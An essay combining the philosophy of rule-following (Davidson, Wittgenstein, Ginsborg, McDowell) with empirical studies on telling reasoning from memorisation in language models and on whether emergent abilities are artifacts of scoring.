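Davidson's own essay suggests a way round this by comparing understanding a language to measuring weight. Pounds and kilos record the same weights equally well, and similarly, several translations of someone's language into ours may be equally good. The more there are, the less the language can express. We could apply the same idea to a learner's use of "if". A learner that accepts both modus ponens and affirming the consequent gives a translator no reason to prefer "if" to "and", because both P and Q follow from "P and Q". Once it starts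 rejecting affirming the consequent, "and" no longer fits. Further training might rule out more candidates. We could then describe the middle of the process by the translations that still fit, without ascribing half-beliefs to the learner.

Davidson's wording also fits a gradual change, like going bald, better than a sudden one, like boiling. He requires "a large number" of beliefs that are "roughly" consistent, says there is no fixed list of things one must know about cats, and ends by saying that nobody need be dogmatic about where thought begins. He does see one leap, when a language gains the words "some" and "all", and he finds the sophistication we associate with thought only at that stage. Modus ponens needs only "if", which belongs to a simpler level, so on his account a learner could handle modus ponens perfectly and still fall short of thought.

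Rakoczy (2010), a developmental psychologist, replies in *From Thought to Language to Thought* that describing half-formed minds is what his field does. When an object is hidden in one container, which is then moved to two others in turn, infants from about 18 months search all three. Researchers usually interpret this as reasoning by exclusion: the object is in A, B or C, and it isn't in A, so it must be in B or C. The search alone is weak evidence for this, since a habit of looking everywhere would produce it too. Rakoczy mentions better evidence, that children search faster as fewer places remain, but it comes from children some years older.

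*Animals, thoughts and concepts* grants that holism teaches something about how far thought depends on language, but still concludes that animals can have simple thoughts. Pérez, in *Is Thought Without Language Possible?*, finds Davidson's notion of thought adequate for the theory of knowledge but not for explaining how thought emerges. Nonconceptual content may help explain this. A creature has such content when it represents the world as being a certain way without having the concepts needed to describe it. According to *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity*, Bermúdez argued that nonconceptual content can explain how a newborn comes to use concepts only if a creature with no concepts at all can have such content.

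### Light dawning over the whole

In *On Certainty*, written between 1949 and 1951, Wittgenstein accepted holism without holding that the whole is acquired in one leap. He wrote in remark 141 that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions, and added, "Light dawns gradually over the whole". At daybreak all the fields brighten slowly and at the same time, as in the case where all ten standards strengthen together.

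In the notes, Wittgenstein also compares the propositions we use as standards to a river bed, and the propositions we test against them to the water running through it. Over time water can harden into bed, and there is no sharp division between them, so the same proposition may be tested at one time and serve as a rule for testing at another. If so, a learner could come to treat something *as a standard* by degrees, which is more than learning additional facts by degrees.

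Thornton (2021) complains in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?* that the image of dawn neatly sums up the fact that some such process happens but does little to show how. A gradualist can be more specific by describing partial grasp in terms of range, robustness and self-correction. Range is the variety of subjects on which a learner applies the rule. Robustness is how well its use of the rule survives rewording, distraction and conclusions that sound false. Self-correction is how often it notices and repairs its own lapses. Each of these comes in degrees, and a learner can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, one learner might apply modus ponens to every subject but lose it whenever the wording changes, while another applies it steadily but only to weather. Neither simply has a better grasp than the other, so a single percentage would be misleading.

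Someone who favours a threshold can point out that temperature also comes in degrees, yet 100°C is not an arbitrary point for water, which behaves differently in many ways once it reaches it. For reasoning to have a similar threshold, range, robustness and self-correction would have to rise sharply together at some point in training, and only measured learning curves can show whether they do. Otherwise, a threshold for competence is a pass mark, which may be useful but is a matter of choice.

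### Going on before having the rule

*Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg, 2011) describes a stage that seems to lie in Davidson's gap. A child has learned to count by twos by copying other people. She gets to 40 and says "42". Asked whether she should have said "43", she is surprised and insists that 42 comes next. She can't explain why, and may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" Ginsborg thinks the child takes "42" to be appropriate to what she has said so far, without taking it to conform to a rule. Ginsborg calls this primitive normativity.

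Ginsborg argues for this view by considering how a child could learn a rule. If the child already needed the rule "add two" to count by twos, counting could not be how she came to grasp it. If she had only a trained response, like a parrot that says "green" when it sees green things, it is hard to see how getting better at the response would bring her closer to a rule. A sense that some things belong together would give her something to build on. Ginsborg admits that she can't definitively rule out either of the first two possibilities.

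Ginsborg also says that the child's natural way of responding to training, rather than the sense of fit, explains why the child says "42", just as it explains the parrot's answer. This makes the sense of fit hard to detect, especially in a language model, whose training text is full of people insisting that they are right. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) objects that Ginsborg is wrong to deny that a speaker's understanding guides their use of a word. Thornton has a related worry that a child with no conception of what she is doing isn't really following anything. He prefers to credit her with a local conception, which she can express by pointing to examples. A child sorting toys, for example, might have a conception of green that covers bright green toys but leaves her baffled by dark greens or green glass.

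This makes the idea of partial grasp precise. It also answers a puzzle from Jerry Fodor, who argued that nobody can learn the concept green. Learning it would mean testing the hypothesis that it applies to green things, and only someone who already has the concept can frame that hypothesis. Thornton's child can avoid the puzzle by comparing other people's use of "green" with the narrower conception she already has. A network avoids it differently, because gradient descent changes its weights without the network framing any hypothesis. Fodor might not have called that learning, since he contrasted learning with getting a concept from a pill or a bang on the head.

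Thornton acknowledges that the local conception does not help with the first step, because a child who has a local conception is already responding to reasons. John McDowell's account of upbringing has the same gap. McDowell separates the space of reasons, where we ask what justifies a thought, from the realm of law, where we explain events by natural laws. Children enter the space of reasons by learning a first language, and he says adults cajole them into it. At first a child responds blindly to the sounds people make, but later it hears them as expressing thoughts and means its own words in the same way. McDowell borrows Wittgenstein's phrase about the dawning light for this change, and adds that it can't stop at a few sentences, since the child is working its way into a conception of the world. But he also denies that anyone can explain reasons in terms of natural laws, and Thornton argues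 that a step-by-step account of the child's entry would threaten to do that. McDowell can therefore call the change gradual, but he has trouble describing any part of it.

### One learner at three stages

A learner might at first accept modus ponens only for familiar subjects such as rain and food. Later it might also accept "If Dax is a wug, Dax glips. Dax is a wug. So Dax glips." Later still, it might object when other speakers accept such premises and deny the conclusion. At each stage it would reject affirming the consequent on the subjects it can handle, and its other abilities would grow at the same time.

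| Position | Familiar subjects only | Nonsense words too | Corrects others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | In between, with no good description | Still in between, unless much else is in place | A thinker, if it has a full language and shares a world with those it corrects |
| Partial grasp, after Wittgenstein | Narrow grasp | Wide grasp | Wide grasp, with a sign of self-correction to come |
| Ginsborg | A trained response, or a sense of fit without the rule | The same two possibilities | A sense of fit, perhaps still without the rule |
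| McDowell | Blind response, or a local conception as Thornton describes it | The same, over a wider range | Responding to reasons, if its objections express thoughts |

The positions differ most over nonsense words. A tester counts success with a word like "wug" as a big advance. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes sceptics who think that language models succeed mainly on cases similar to their training examples, and success with "wug" is some evidence against that. Ginsborg would be less impressed. Her parrot, trained only on green things that are opaque and inedible, goes on to say "green" to a green apple and a translucent green cup, so the ability to generalise to new cases does not distinguish the child from the parrot.

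Correcting others doesn't settle the matter either. Ginsborg imagines a child laying out rods of two, four, six and eight units who is sure that another child is wrong to add the nine, although she hasn't yet grasped that each rod is two units longer than the last. So a learner could correct people about rain before it could manage nonsense words at all. Davidson thinks the idea of error depends on creatures reacting to each other and to a world they share, so a network that has only ever received text would seem to lack that idea, however apt its objections were.

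Davidson's demands apply to becoming a thinker. He counts an adult who can use modus ponens only on familiar subjects as a thinker with weak logic, and he notes that even Frege and Quine wrote books based on inconsistent logics. Holism allows someone who already thinks to learn a further standard slowly and partially. But for a network that starts from random weights, it predicts that related standards will improve together. Slow improvement in all of them over the same stretch of training would fit holism well, while a model that applied modus ponens to any subject but did not classify accepting the premises and denying the conclusion as an error would be a problem for it.

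## How reasoning is told apart from memorised patterns

To find out whether related standards improve together during training, researchers need to tell whether an answer comes from a standard or from memory. A model can reach a right answer in at least four ways, though people often treat reasoning and memorising as the only two.

Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 12 trays with 15 rolls each and selling 30. If this exact problem was in its training data, the model may reproduce the stored answer, 150, which is verbatim recall. If the training data contained the same problem about a cook called Tom, the model may reproduce that answer, which is near-copy recall. It may instead apply a learned heuristic of multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third. Or it may work out what the story implies and calculate that, which is a general procedure.

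All four give 150 for the original problem. With 13 trays the answer becomes 165, and both kinds of recall fail while the heuristic still works. If the baker has the original 12 trays but bakes 30 more rolls instead of selling 30, the answer is 210, but the heuristic still gives 150. Only the general procedure gets all three versions right.

The four ways are points on a scale. A copy can be more or less exact, and a heuristic can cover ten cases or ten million. The same model can also recall one answer and calculate the next.

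Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, divide the scale differently. They use "memorisation" only for reproducing a text almost word for word, and "comprehension" for learned associations that give the right answer even after rewording, which would include many heuristics. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, where both the next step and when to stop depend on what the search has found so far. By this definition, a single use of modus ponens hardly counts as reasoning. That may suit designers of hard benchmarks, but it is too strict here, since a person who draws a conclusion in one step because the premises support it has still reasoned.

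They also point out that a question's place on the scale depends on the model's training. A model that has seen only three school maths problems may have to work out the fourth. After it has seen 10,000, the next may be familiar enough to solve with a learned pattern. The same benchmark can therefore test reasoning in one model and recall in another.

### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass every test of a given length by verbatim recall alone. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into, for example, an hour. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with the next line. Its replies are as good as its programmers could make them, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour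 is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

A table of the sums of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and fits in a small file. It would answer every addition question in that range correctly, so no test within the range, however thorough, can distinguish the table from a program that adds.

Nobody could build Block's conversation machine, because its list would be far too long. His argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle, but the length of the list matters a great deal when testing a real model. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many for any computer to store in a table. If a model correctly adds such numbers when a tester picks them at random, it isn't looking up the sums. A fixed, published test is much weaker evidence against memorisation, because its questions may already be in the training data.

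However, a range of problems too large to memorise rules out only recall. Heuristics take little space to store, and a few of them may cover most of the problems.

### Changing the problem

The most common test is to alter a problem and see whether the answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains why the test should use two kinds of alteration. Models sometimes answered school maths problems correctly with no written reasoning, so they had either worked out the answer internally or remembered it. If a small edit changes the problem's meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that remembers may repeat the old one. A paraphrase should not affect a reasoning model's answer, but it may change the answer of a model that depends on the original wording.

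A model that passes in both directions is probably not reciting. It may still be using a heuristic, as the version with 13 trays shows, so the tester must also change the problem's structure, for example by having the baker bake more rolls.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the altered problem may be more difficult. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote school maths problems with less common numbers. Some versions multiplied each number by a prime between 10 and 30 and added another, which might turn 12 into 173. Others used decimals or binary. The accuracy of OLMo 2, an open model from 2024 with 13 billion weights, fell from 82% to 26%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of heavy reliance on memorised patterns. But arithmetic with 173 is harder than with 12, and a person who fully understood the problem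 would also make more mistakes in binary. The result from this 2024 model is also weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

Changing names and facts while keeping the structure avoids part of this difficulty. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced names and other details in documents with fictitious ones, then asked questions that required reasoning from the text. Where the replacement changed the right answer, all nine models did worse on the fictitious version, each by a statistically significant margin. Where the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5.

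So familiarity still helps current models when they reason from a text. But a significant drop can be small, and it is compatible with a general procedure that stored knowledge sometimes disrupts. People also reason better about some contents than others. Reporting only that a model "failed the perturbation test" would not distinguish a model that loses a few points on invented names from one that loses everything.

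### Knights and knaves

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a test from knights-and-knaves puzzles, each with altered versions of about the same difficulty. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that he and Ann are both knights. If Ben were a knight, both would be knights, but then Ann's claim would be false. So Ben is a knave, Ann's claim is true, and Ann is a knight.

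If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", he can't be a knave, because his claim would then be true and knaves never say anything true. So Ben is a knight and Ann is the knave. Changing one sentence reverses the whole answer, although the method of solving the puzzle is the same.

The researchers wrote a program that generates such puzzles for two to eight people, solves them, and alters them in six ways. Two alterations change the logic by replacing a whole claim or part of one. The other four change the language by giving people unusual names, reordering the claims, renaming the two roles, or swapping the roles so that knights lie.

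They then fine-tuned two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,000 puzzles of each size (200 for two people). Some models saw only the puzzles and answers, and others also saw worked steps. To measure memorisation, they combined two numbers. Accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves, and consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

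A model with an accuracy of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.6 has a score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. Out of 100 puzzles, it solves 90, but after the change it solves only 54 of those and fails the other 36. A low score can mean either that a model reasons well or that it solves almost nothing, so readers need the accuracy to interpret the score.

The score also counts every puzzle that a model solves but then fails once it is altered as memorised. A model that has memorised nothing but has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, altered or not, would have an accuracy and consistency of 0.6, and so a score of 0.24. Comparing scores on training puzzles and new ones is therefore better evidence than the score alone. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuned models generally had higher memorisation scores on the puzzles they had trained on than on new ones. Scores reached about 0.5 on the hardest training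 puzzles, which had eight people.

But the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. As fine-tuning went on, the memorisation score on the training puzzles rose, while the share of solved puzzles that a small change could spoil fell. Both can happen because the score is accuracy multiplied by that share. If a model goes from accuracy of 0.4 and consistency of 0.3 to accuracy of 0.9 and consistency of 0.6, its score rises from 0.28 to 0.36, even though changes now spoil only 40% of its solutions instead of 70%.

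Other results also suggest that the improvement was real. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. After training on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with no worked steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from near zero. Guessing would solve about one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles, so the model can't have stored them all.

Llama3-8B gradually got better at solving puzzles correctly even when every answer it was trained on was wrong, with at least one person's role reversed. It can't have done this by repeating the training answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still right in each answer. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every training answer was wrong, but it did when half or fewer were.

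They also looked for signs of the puzzle's logic inside Llama3-8B by training a simple classifier to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier was almost perfectly accurate when it used activity from about the middle of the network. But they tested it on the same claims they had trained it on, which made a high score easier to get. The better evidence is that the classifier did much worse on the model before fine-tuning.

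So memorising and generalising grew together. The experiment covered only fine-tuning on one kind of puzzle, and pretraining may go differently. Still, it shows that finding memorised answers at a checkpoint does not mean that the model has learned nothing else.

Swapping the roles had a much larger effect. The altered puzzle states that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, a counterfactual rule that contradicts what the model has learned elsewhere. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition and continued to treat knights as truthful.

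If a model has missed the swapped rule in a knights-and-knaves puzzle, its score exaggerates how much it has memorised. The usual rule requires a knight's claim to be true and the swapped rule requires it to be false, so no set of labels for the islanders can satisfy both. A model that reasoned flawlessly by the usual rule would therefore get every swapped puzzle wrong, just like a model that recited a stored answer. Random guessing would do better, solving about one in eight puzzles with three islanders. Success with a counterfactual rule is strong evidence against recall, since the stored answers are wrong. Before concluding anything from a failure, a tester should check that the model has taken in the rule, perhaps by first asking it whether knights tell the truth on this island.

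Before any fine-tuning, Xie and colleagues also tested 17 existing models on the puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles. None of the others solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones, though these figures are now out of date.

### Tracing answers to training text

All these tests infer the source of an answer from the pattern of successes and failures. Researchers with access to the training data can look for the source more directly. In principle, they could remove one document from the data, train the model again, and see whether it still gives the answer. Repeating this for millions of documents would cost far too much, so they estimate the result with an influence function:

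influence of document x on an answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's loss on the document, and its gradient ∇L(x) shows how learning from the document changes the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts for the shape of the loss around the trained weights. f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f shows how that log-probability changes with the weights. A document has a high positive influence if learning from it makes the answer more probable.

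Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 maths questions. The factual questions asked for facts such as the height of the tallest mountain. The maths questions asked for the value of an expression such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a simple equation.

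The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For maths questions, the researchers found the answer in these documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Other documents contained answers to many of the separate steps, but had little influence.

The influential documents for maths questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, they included code and textbook formulas for calculating a slope. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, even when the numbers differed, whereas most factual questions each had their own set of influential documents.

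The main weakness is that 5 million documents are only a small sample of what the models were trained on, so the answers to the maths questions may have come from rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, because the documents they did find were so relevant, and because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not share influential documents the way the maths questions did. It would also be odd for a model to learn to subtract small numbers by recalling rare texts. A narrower limit is that they chose types of problem that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the results concern only reasoning that usually succeeds.

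This evidence makes it unlikely that the models recalled these answers from exact or near copies. It doesn't establish that they had learned a general procedure, since a text that works through similar sums could instead teach a set of heuristics. Telling the two apart requires examining how the model processes the numbers.

### Many small rules in place of a method

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models, chiefly Llama3-8B, solve short sums such as "226 − 68 =". They first identified which parts of the model matter by replacing one part's activity with its activity during a different sum and measuring how much the answer's probability changed. About 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of a layer's units, were enough to account for most of the model's success.

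Most of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. The researchers could assign 91% of the important units to at least one such type. Each unit made some answers a little more likely, and the right answer, 158, became the most likely because several units raised its probability. No single unit computed it. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of simple rules a bag of heuristics, and place it between memorising and a robust algorithm.

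To check that the rules caused the answers, they switched off all the units belonging to one rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. Switching off the units for every rule that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much further. Sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant units than sums it got right, but those units gave the correct answer less support in total, so the mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules.

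Finding that a model combines many partial rules in no particular order does not prove that it lacks a procedure, because enough such rules can amount to one. Take 226 − 68 again, and suppose that one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results from 155 to 165. Each rule is crude, but only 158 satisfies all three. Exact rules can work for a whole range of numbers. Any number from 0 to 1,000 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, so three sets of rules about remainders would give a correct method of subtraction within that range.

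People also use memorised facts when they do sums on paper. A child who adds in columns remembers that 7 + 8 is 15 and carries the 1. The child reuses the same small table in every column, so the method works for numbers of any length. By contrast, a unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 does not help to subtract seven-digit numbers. Within a bounded range, a large enough bag of heuristics can amount to a procedure, though an inelegant one. Beyond that range, the model needs parts it can reuse on new cases, and the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found seem poorly suited to that. They caution that their models read numbers up to about 1,000 as single tokens. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to column subtraction, and a small network trained only on modular addition did learn a general circuit.

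The same study examined saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with a public training history, and found that the final set of heuristic units built up steadily. At each checkpoint, the units that would remain at the end of training already accounted for most of the heuristics' effect, 79% on average, so the model does not seem to have relied on an earlier method that was later replaced. But the analysis started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic. The results therefore show that the heuristics developed gradually after the ability had appeared, but not how suddenly it appeared.

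### Recall inside written reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to judge those steps as well as the final answer. But these steps can also contain memorised pieces. A model may set up a problem correctly and then write a number only because it often follows the preceding words.

Li and colleagues tried to detect this in OLMo 2, whose training text is public and searchable. For each token the model wrote, they took the 20 candidates it rated most likely and counted how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training text. If the model's ranking closely matches the ranking by frequency, the token gets a high score for local memorisation. Two other scores measure the influence of words in the question and of words earlier in the answer. In one case, the model was counting how often a fruit appeared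 in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, and the local score was 0.81 out of 1.

Correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on problems with rare numbers or unusual formats. Continuing in familiar ways therefore behaved like a heuristic, helping on familiar problems and doing harm on others.

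Li and colleagues also report that local memorisation was the dominant source of up to 67% of wrong tokens. "Dominant" means only that the local score was the largest of the three, which can happen even when all three are low. The scores are also correlations. A continuation may be common because it is usually right, so a model that calculated the answer would get a high score as well. The token with the highest score was one of the wrong ones 31% of the time, against 14% for a random choice, so the method is a useful guide to where to look for recall. Showing that recall caused an error would require intervening in the model.

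### A direction for reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) intervened on models' internal activity. At a given layer, this activity is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers averaged the points for questions that call for reasoning and, separately, the points for questions that call for recall. The line from the recall average to the reasoning average gives a direction, and a question's position along it separates the two groups well in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

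They then pushed the models' activity along this direction as the models answered questions. Pushing towards the reasoning side usually improved scores on reasoning questions, and pushing the other way usually improved recall. One model's score rose from 29% to 45% on the reasoning questions of a broad exam, but on two sets of school maths problems the gains ranged from nothing to about 6 points.

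In one test, Hong and colleagues used GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing the numbers and other details in 100 well-known school maths problems. When they pushed the models away from the reasoning side, accuracy fell more on the altered problems than on the originals. A slight push improved accuracy on the originals a little. One would expect this if the models partly remembered the originals, which have long been public, but had to work out the altered versions.

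It is less clear whether the direction represents reasoning itself. It separates types of question, and a model can answer a maths question from memory, as Hong and colleagues' own result suggests. Maths questions are also worded differently from questions about capital cities. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) measured how much this matters, using 200 maths questions and 200 trivia questions of similar length. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, a single direction sorted them with 99.75% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the questions' vocabulary reached 96%, so most of the separation could come from the wording. However, Hong and colleagues found that their direction works across subjects and languages and that pushing along it changes performance, which wording alone would not explain. Nabi's study is also small and was done by a single independent researcher.

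Nabi also compared the model with a public version that had undergone reinforcement learning on school maths problems. The two groups of questions were still almost perfectly separable, but along a different direction. On a measure where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the old and new directions scored 0.45 on average. Researchers who want to follow reasoning through training would therefore have to find the direction separately at each checkpoint. If they kept measuring only the direction from an earlier checkpoint, they could see the signal weaken and think the model was losing the distinction when it was only representing it differently.

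## What counts as gradual, and how measurement can mislead

Once researchers have a sign of reasoning they trust, in a model's answers or its internal activity, they can plot it. Whether the curve looks gradual depends partly on what they put on the horizontal axis and partly on how they score the answers.

### Three horizontal axes

A graph of performance can have training time, model size or problem difficulty on its horizontal axis. Only a graph over training time shows a model learning, because each point is a checkpoint of the same model. In a graph over model size, each point is a different model that has finished training. In a graph over difficulty, each point is a different set of problems given to the same model.

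*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the accuracy of finished models against the difficulty of logic problems. The difficulty score is a count of logical operators, such as "and", "not" and "if", weighted by type, plus a term for the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy stayed fairly level over a range of scores, fell sharply within one or two narrow intervals, and ended near one third, the level of random guessing. The paper compares the sharp drop to water freezing.

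The result is compatible with almost any history of learning, although the comparison may suggest that logical ability also arrives suddenly. Suppose a model can follow two-step arguments after 10,000 training steps, four-step arguments after 20,000, and so on up to ten-step arguments after 50,000, and guesses at anything longer. The length it can handle grows steadily, but at every checkpoint its accuracy collapses beyond some length. A second model might guess at everything until training step 49,000, then handle arguments of up to ten steps by training step 50,000. At the end of training, both models' accuracy would collapse beyond ten steps.

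Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on problems of increasing difficulty. Its accuracy rose, but the collapse began at the same difficulty. They conclude that the limit is intrinsic to current models, but light fine-tuning of one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Even in this experiment, when the model wrote out its steps, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 39% to 47%, which more than doubles its margin over guessing.

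Graphs of scores against model size can mislead too. If a model with 7 billion weights scores at chance and one with 70 billion scores above it, the larger model may have acquired the ability slowly or quickly during its own training. The points on these graphs are also far apart. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, so nobody knows what a PaLM with 200 billion would have scored.

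### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about sudden abilities concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion weights. Writing out intermediate steps helped with maths problems only in models of about 100 billion weights or more.

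Wei and colleagues did not think these sizes were fixed. On 14 tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance although older models two or three times its size had not, perhaps because its training data was better. They also sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, by whether performance jumped. Tasks that involved analogies were among the most likely to show a jump, but tasks labelled as logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to. So even taken at face value, the results don't show that reasoning in general appears suddenly as models grow.

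They already suspected that scoring might be part of the explanation. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved with model size even while accuracy was at chance. But partial-credit and multiple-choice scores also jumped, so they concluded that strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

### The argument that jumps come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into an argument:

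1. As the models in a family get larger, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability p that a model gets a token right therefore rises smoothly.
3. Many tests count an answer as correct only if every token in it is right.
4. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is p^L, where L is the number of tokens in the answer (not the loss).
5. For long answers, p^L stays close to zero over a wide range of p and then climbs steeply.
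6. A small test can't distinguish a score close to zero from zero.
7. So a score can seem to jump although nothing in the models has changed abruptly.

An answer of 10 tokens shows how large the effect is:

| Probability per token (p) | Loss per token | Tokens right, on average | Whole answer right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
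| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the top two rows, the model gets two more tokens right per answer, but its exact-match score, the share of answers with every token right, barely changes. Between the bottom two rows, it gains less than one token per answer, yet the exact-match score rises by 55 points. On a 100-question test, a model with a true score of 0.1% would get every question wrong about nine times in ten, and so appear to lack the ability entirely.

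Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact-match scoring, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed to correct the answer, and the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact-match scoring.

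They also deliberately produced an apparent jump in ability by changing the measure. They trained small networks of different sizes to reproduce images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to do something the smaller ones could not.

For BIG-Bench, they report that two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, account for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. This would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of all tasks that use those two scores, since widely used scores would appear often among the claimed abilities anyway. In a separate count, they rated each curve by dividing the total change in performance by the typical change from one model to the next. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language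 Models* (2025), objects that their cutoff for calling a curve emergent was very demanding, and denies that changing the score makes the claimed abilities disappear.

The argument shows that a score can jump without a jump in the models. Some of the jumps may still have been real, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### When tokens are not independent

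Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the curves it produces resemble the published ones.

The probability that a model writes a particular answer is exactly the probability of its first token times the probability of each later token given the tokens before it, so multiplying probabilities does not require the tokens to be independent. The mistake is to use a single p for every token and every problem.

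Suppose a model gets every token right on half of the problems and every token wrong on the other half. Its average p is 0.5, but it gets 50% of the answers fully right, not 0.1%. A model with a general method for addition might behave roughly like this, because the same method produces all the digits. If it learned the method suddenly, both the exact-match score and the token score would jump, so switching between them would not remove the jump.

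Tokens also differ in how much they matter. Suppose a model answers the rain question with a ten-token sentence that begins with "yes" or "no" and continues with nine tokens of routine wording. Once the model has learned the wording, it gets those nine right every time and the first one right half the time, so its average token score is 0.95. If it then suddenly learns modus ponens, the average rises only to 1, so this smooth score would almost completely hide the one change that involved reasoning.

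The premise that loss falls smoothly has the same difficulty. The well-established smooth curves show loss averaged over large amounts of varied text, as Trott's point about loss would suggest. The argument holds only if loss also falls smoothly on the particular tokens that a test depends on, which the averages alone do not establish.

### Which score measures competence

The blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the problem to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Both measurements are correct, but the post argues that reasoning is often more like clearing the hurdle, because one wrong step in a long chain can ruin everything after it. People also don't always know how to break a task into simpler parts before someone has solved it.

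Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. The sum of 3,512 and 4,176 is 7,688. An answer of 1,688 has one wrong digit but is off by 6,000, while 7,690 has two wrong digits but is off by 2. Edit distance ranks the first answer higher, although a person checking the arithmetic would probably prefer the second.

If reasoning competence is a stable ability, a model that gets 90% of steps right does not yet have it for ten-step proofs, since about two thirds of its proofs contain a mistake. The exact-match score is the better guide to whether the model can do the whole task reliably. But the model had been getting better at the steps for some time before that score rose above zero, so it would be misleading to treat that rise as the first appearance of the ability. To find out how the ability developed, researchers need to score each step, and the steps have to be pieces of reasoning rather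 than digits or routine wording.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Multiplication over many tokens can't explain a jump in accuracy on questions with a one-token answer, such as "yes" or "B". But accuracy could still jump if the model's probability for the right option rose slowly until it passed the others. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored some multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump. They used the Brier score, the squared-error measure in Joyce's theorem, and the jumps disappeared.

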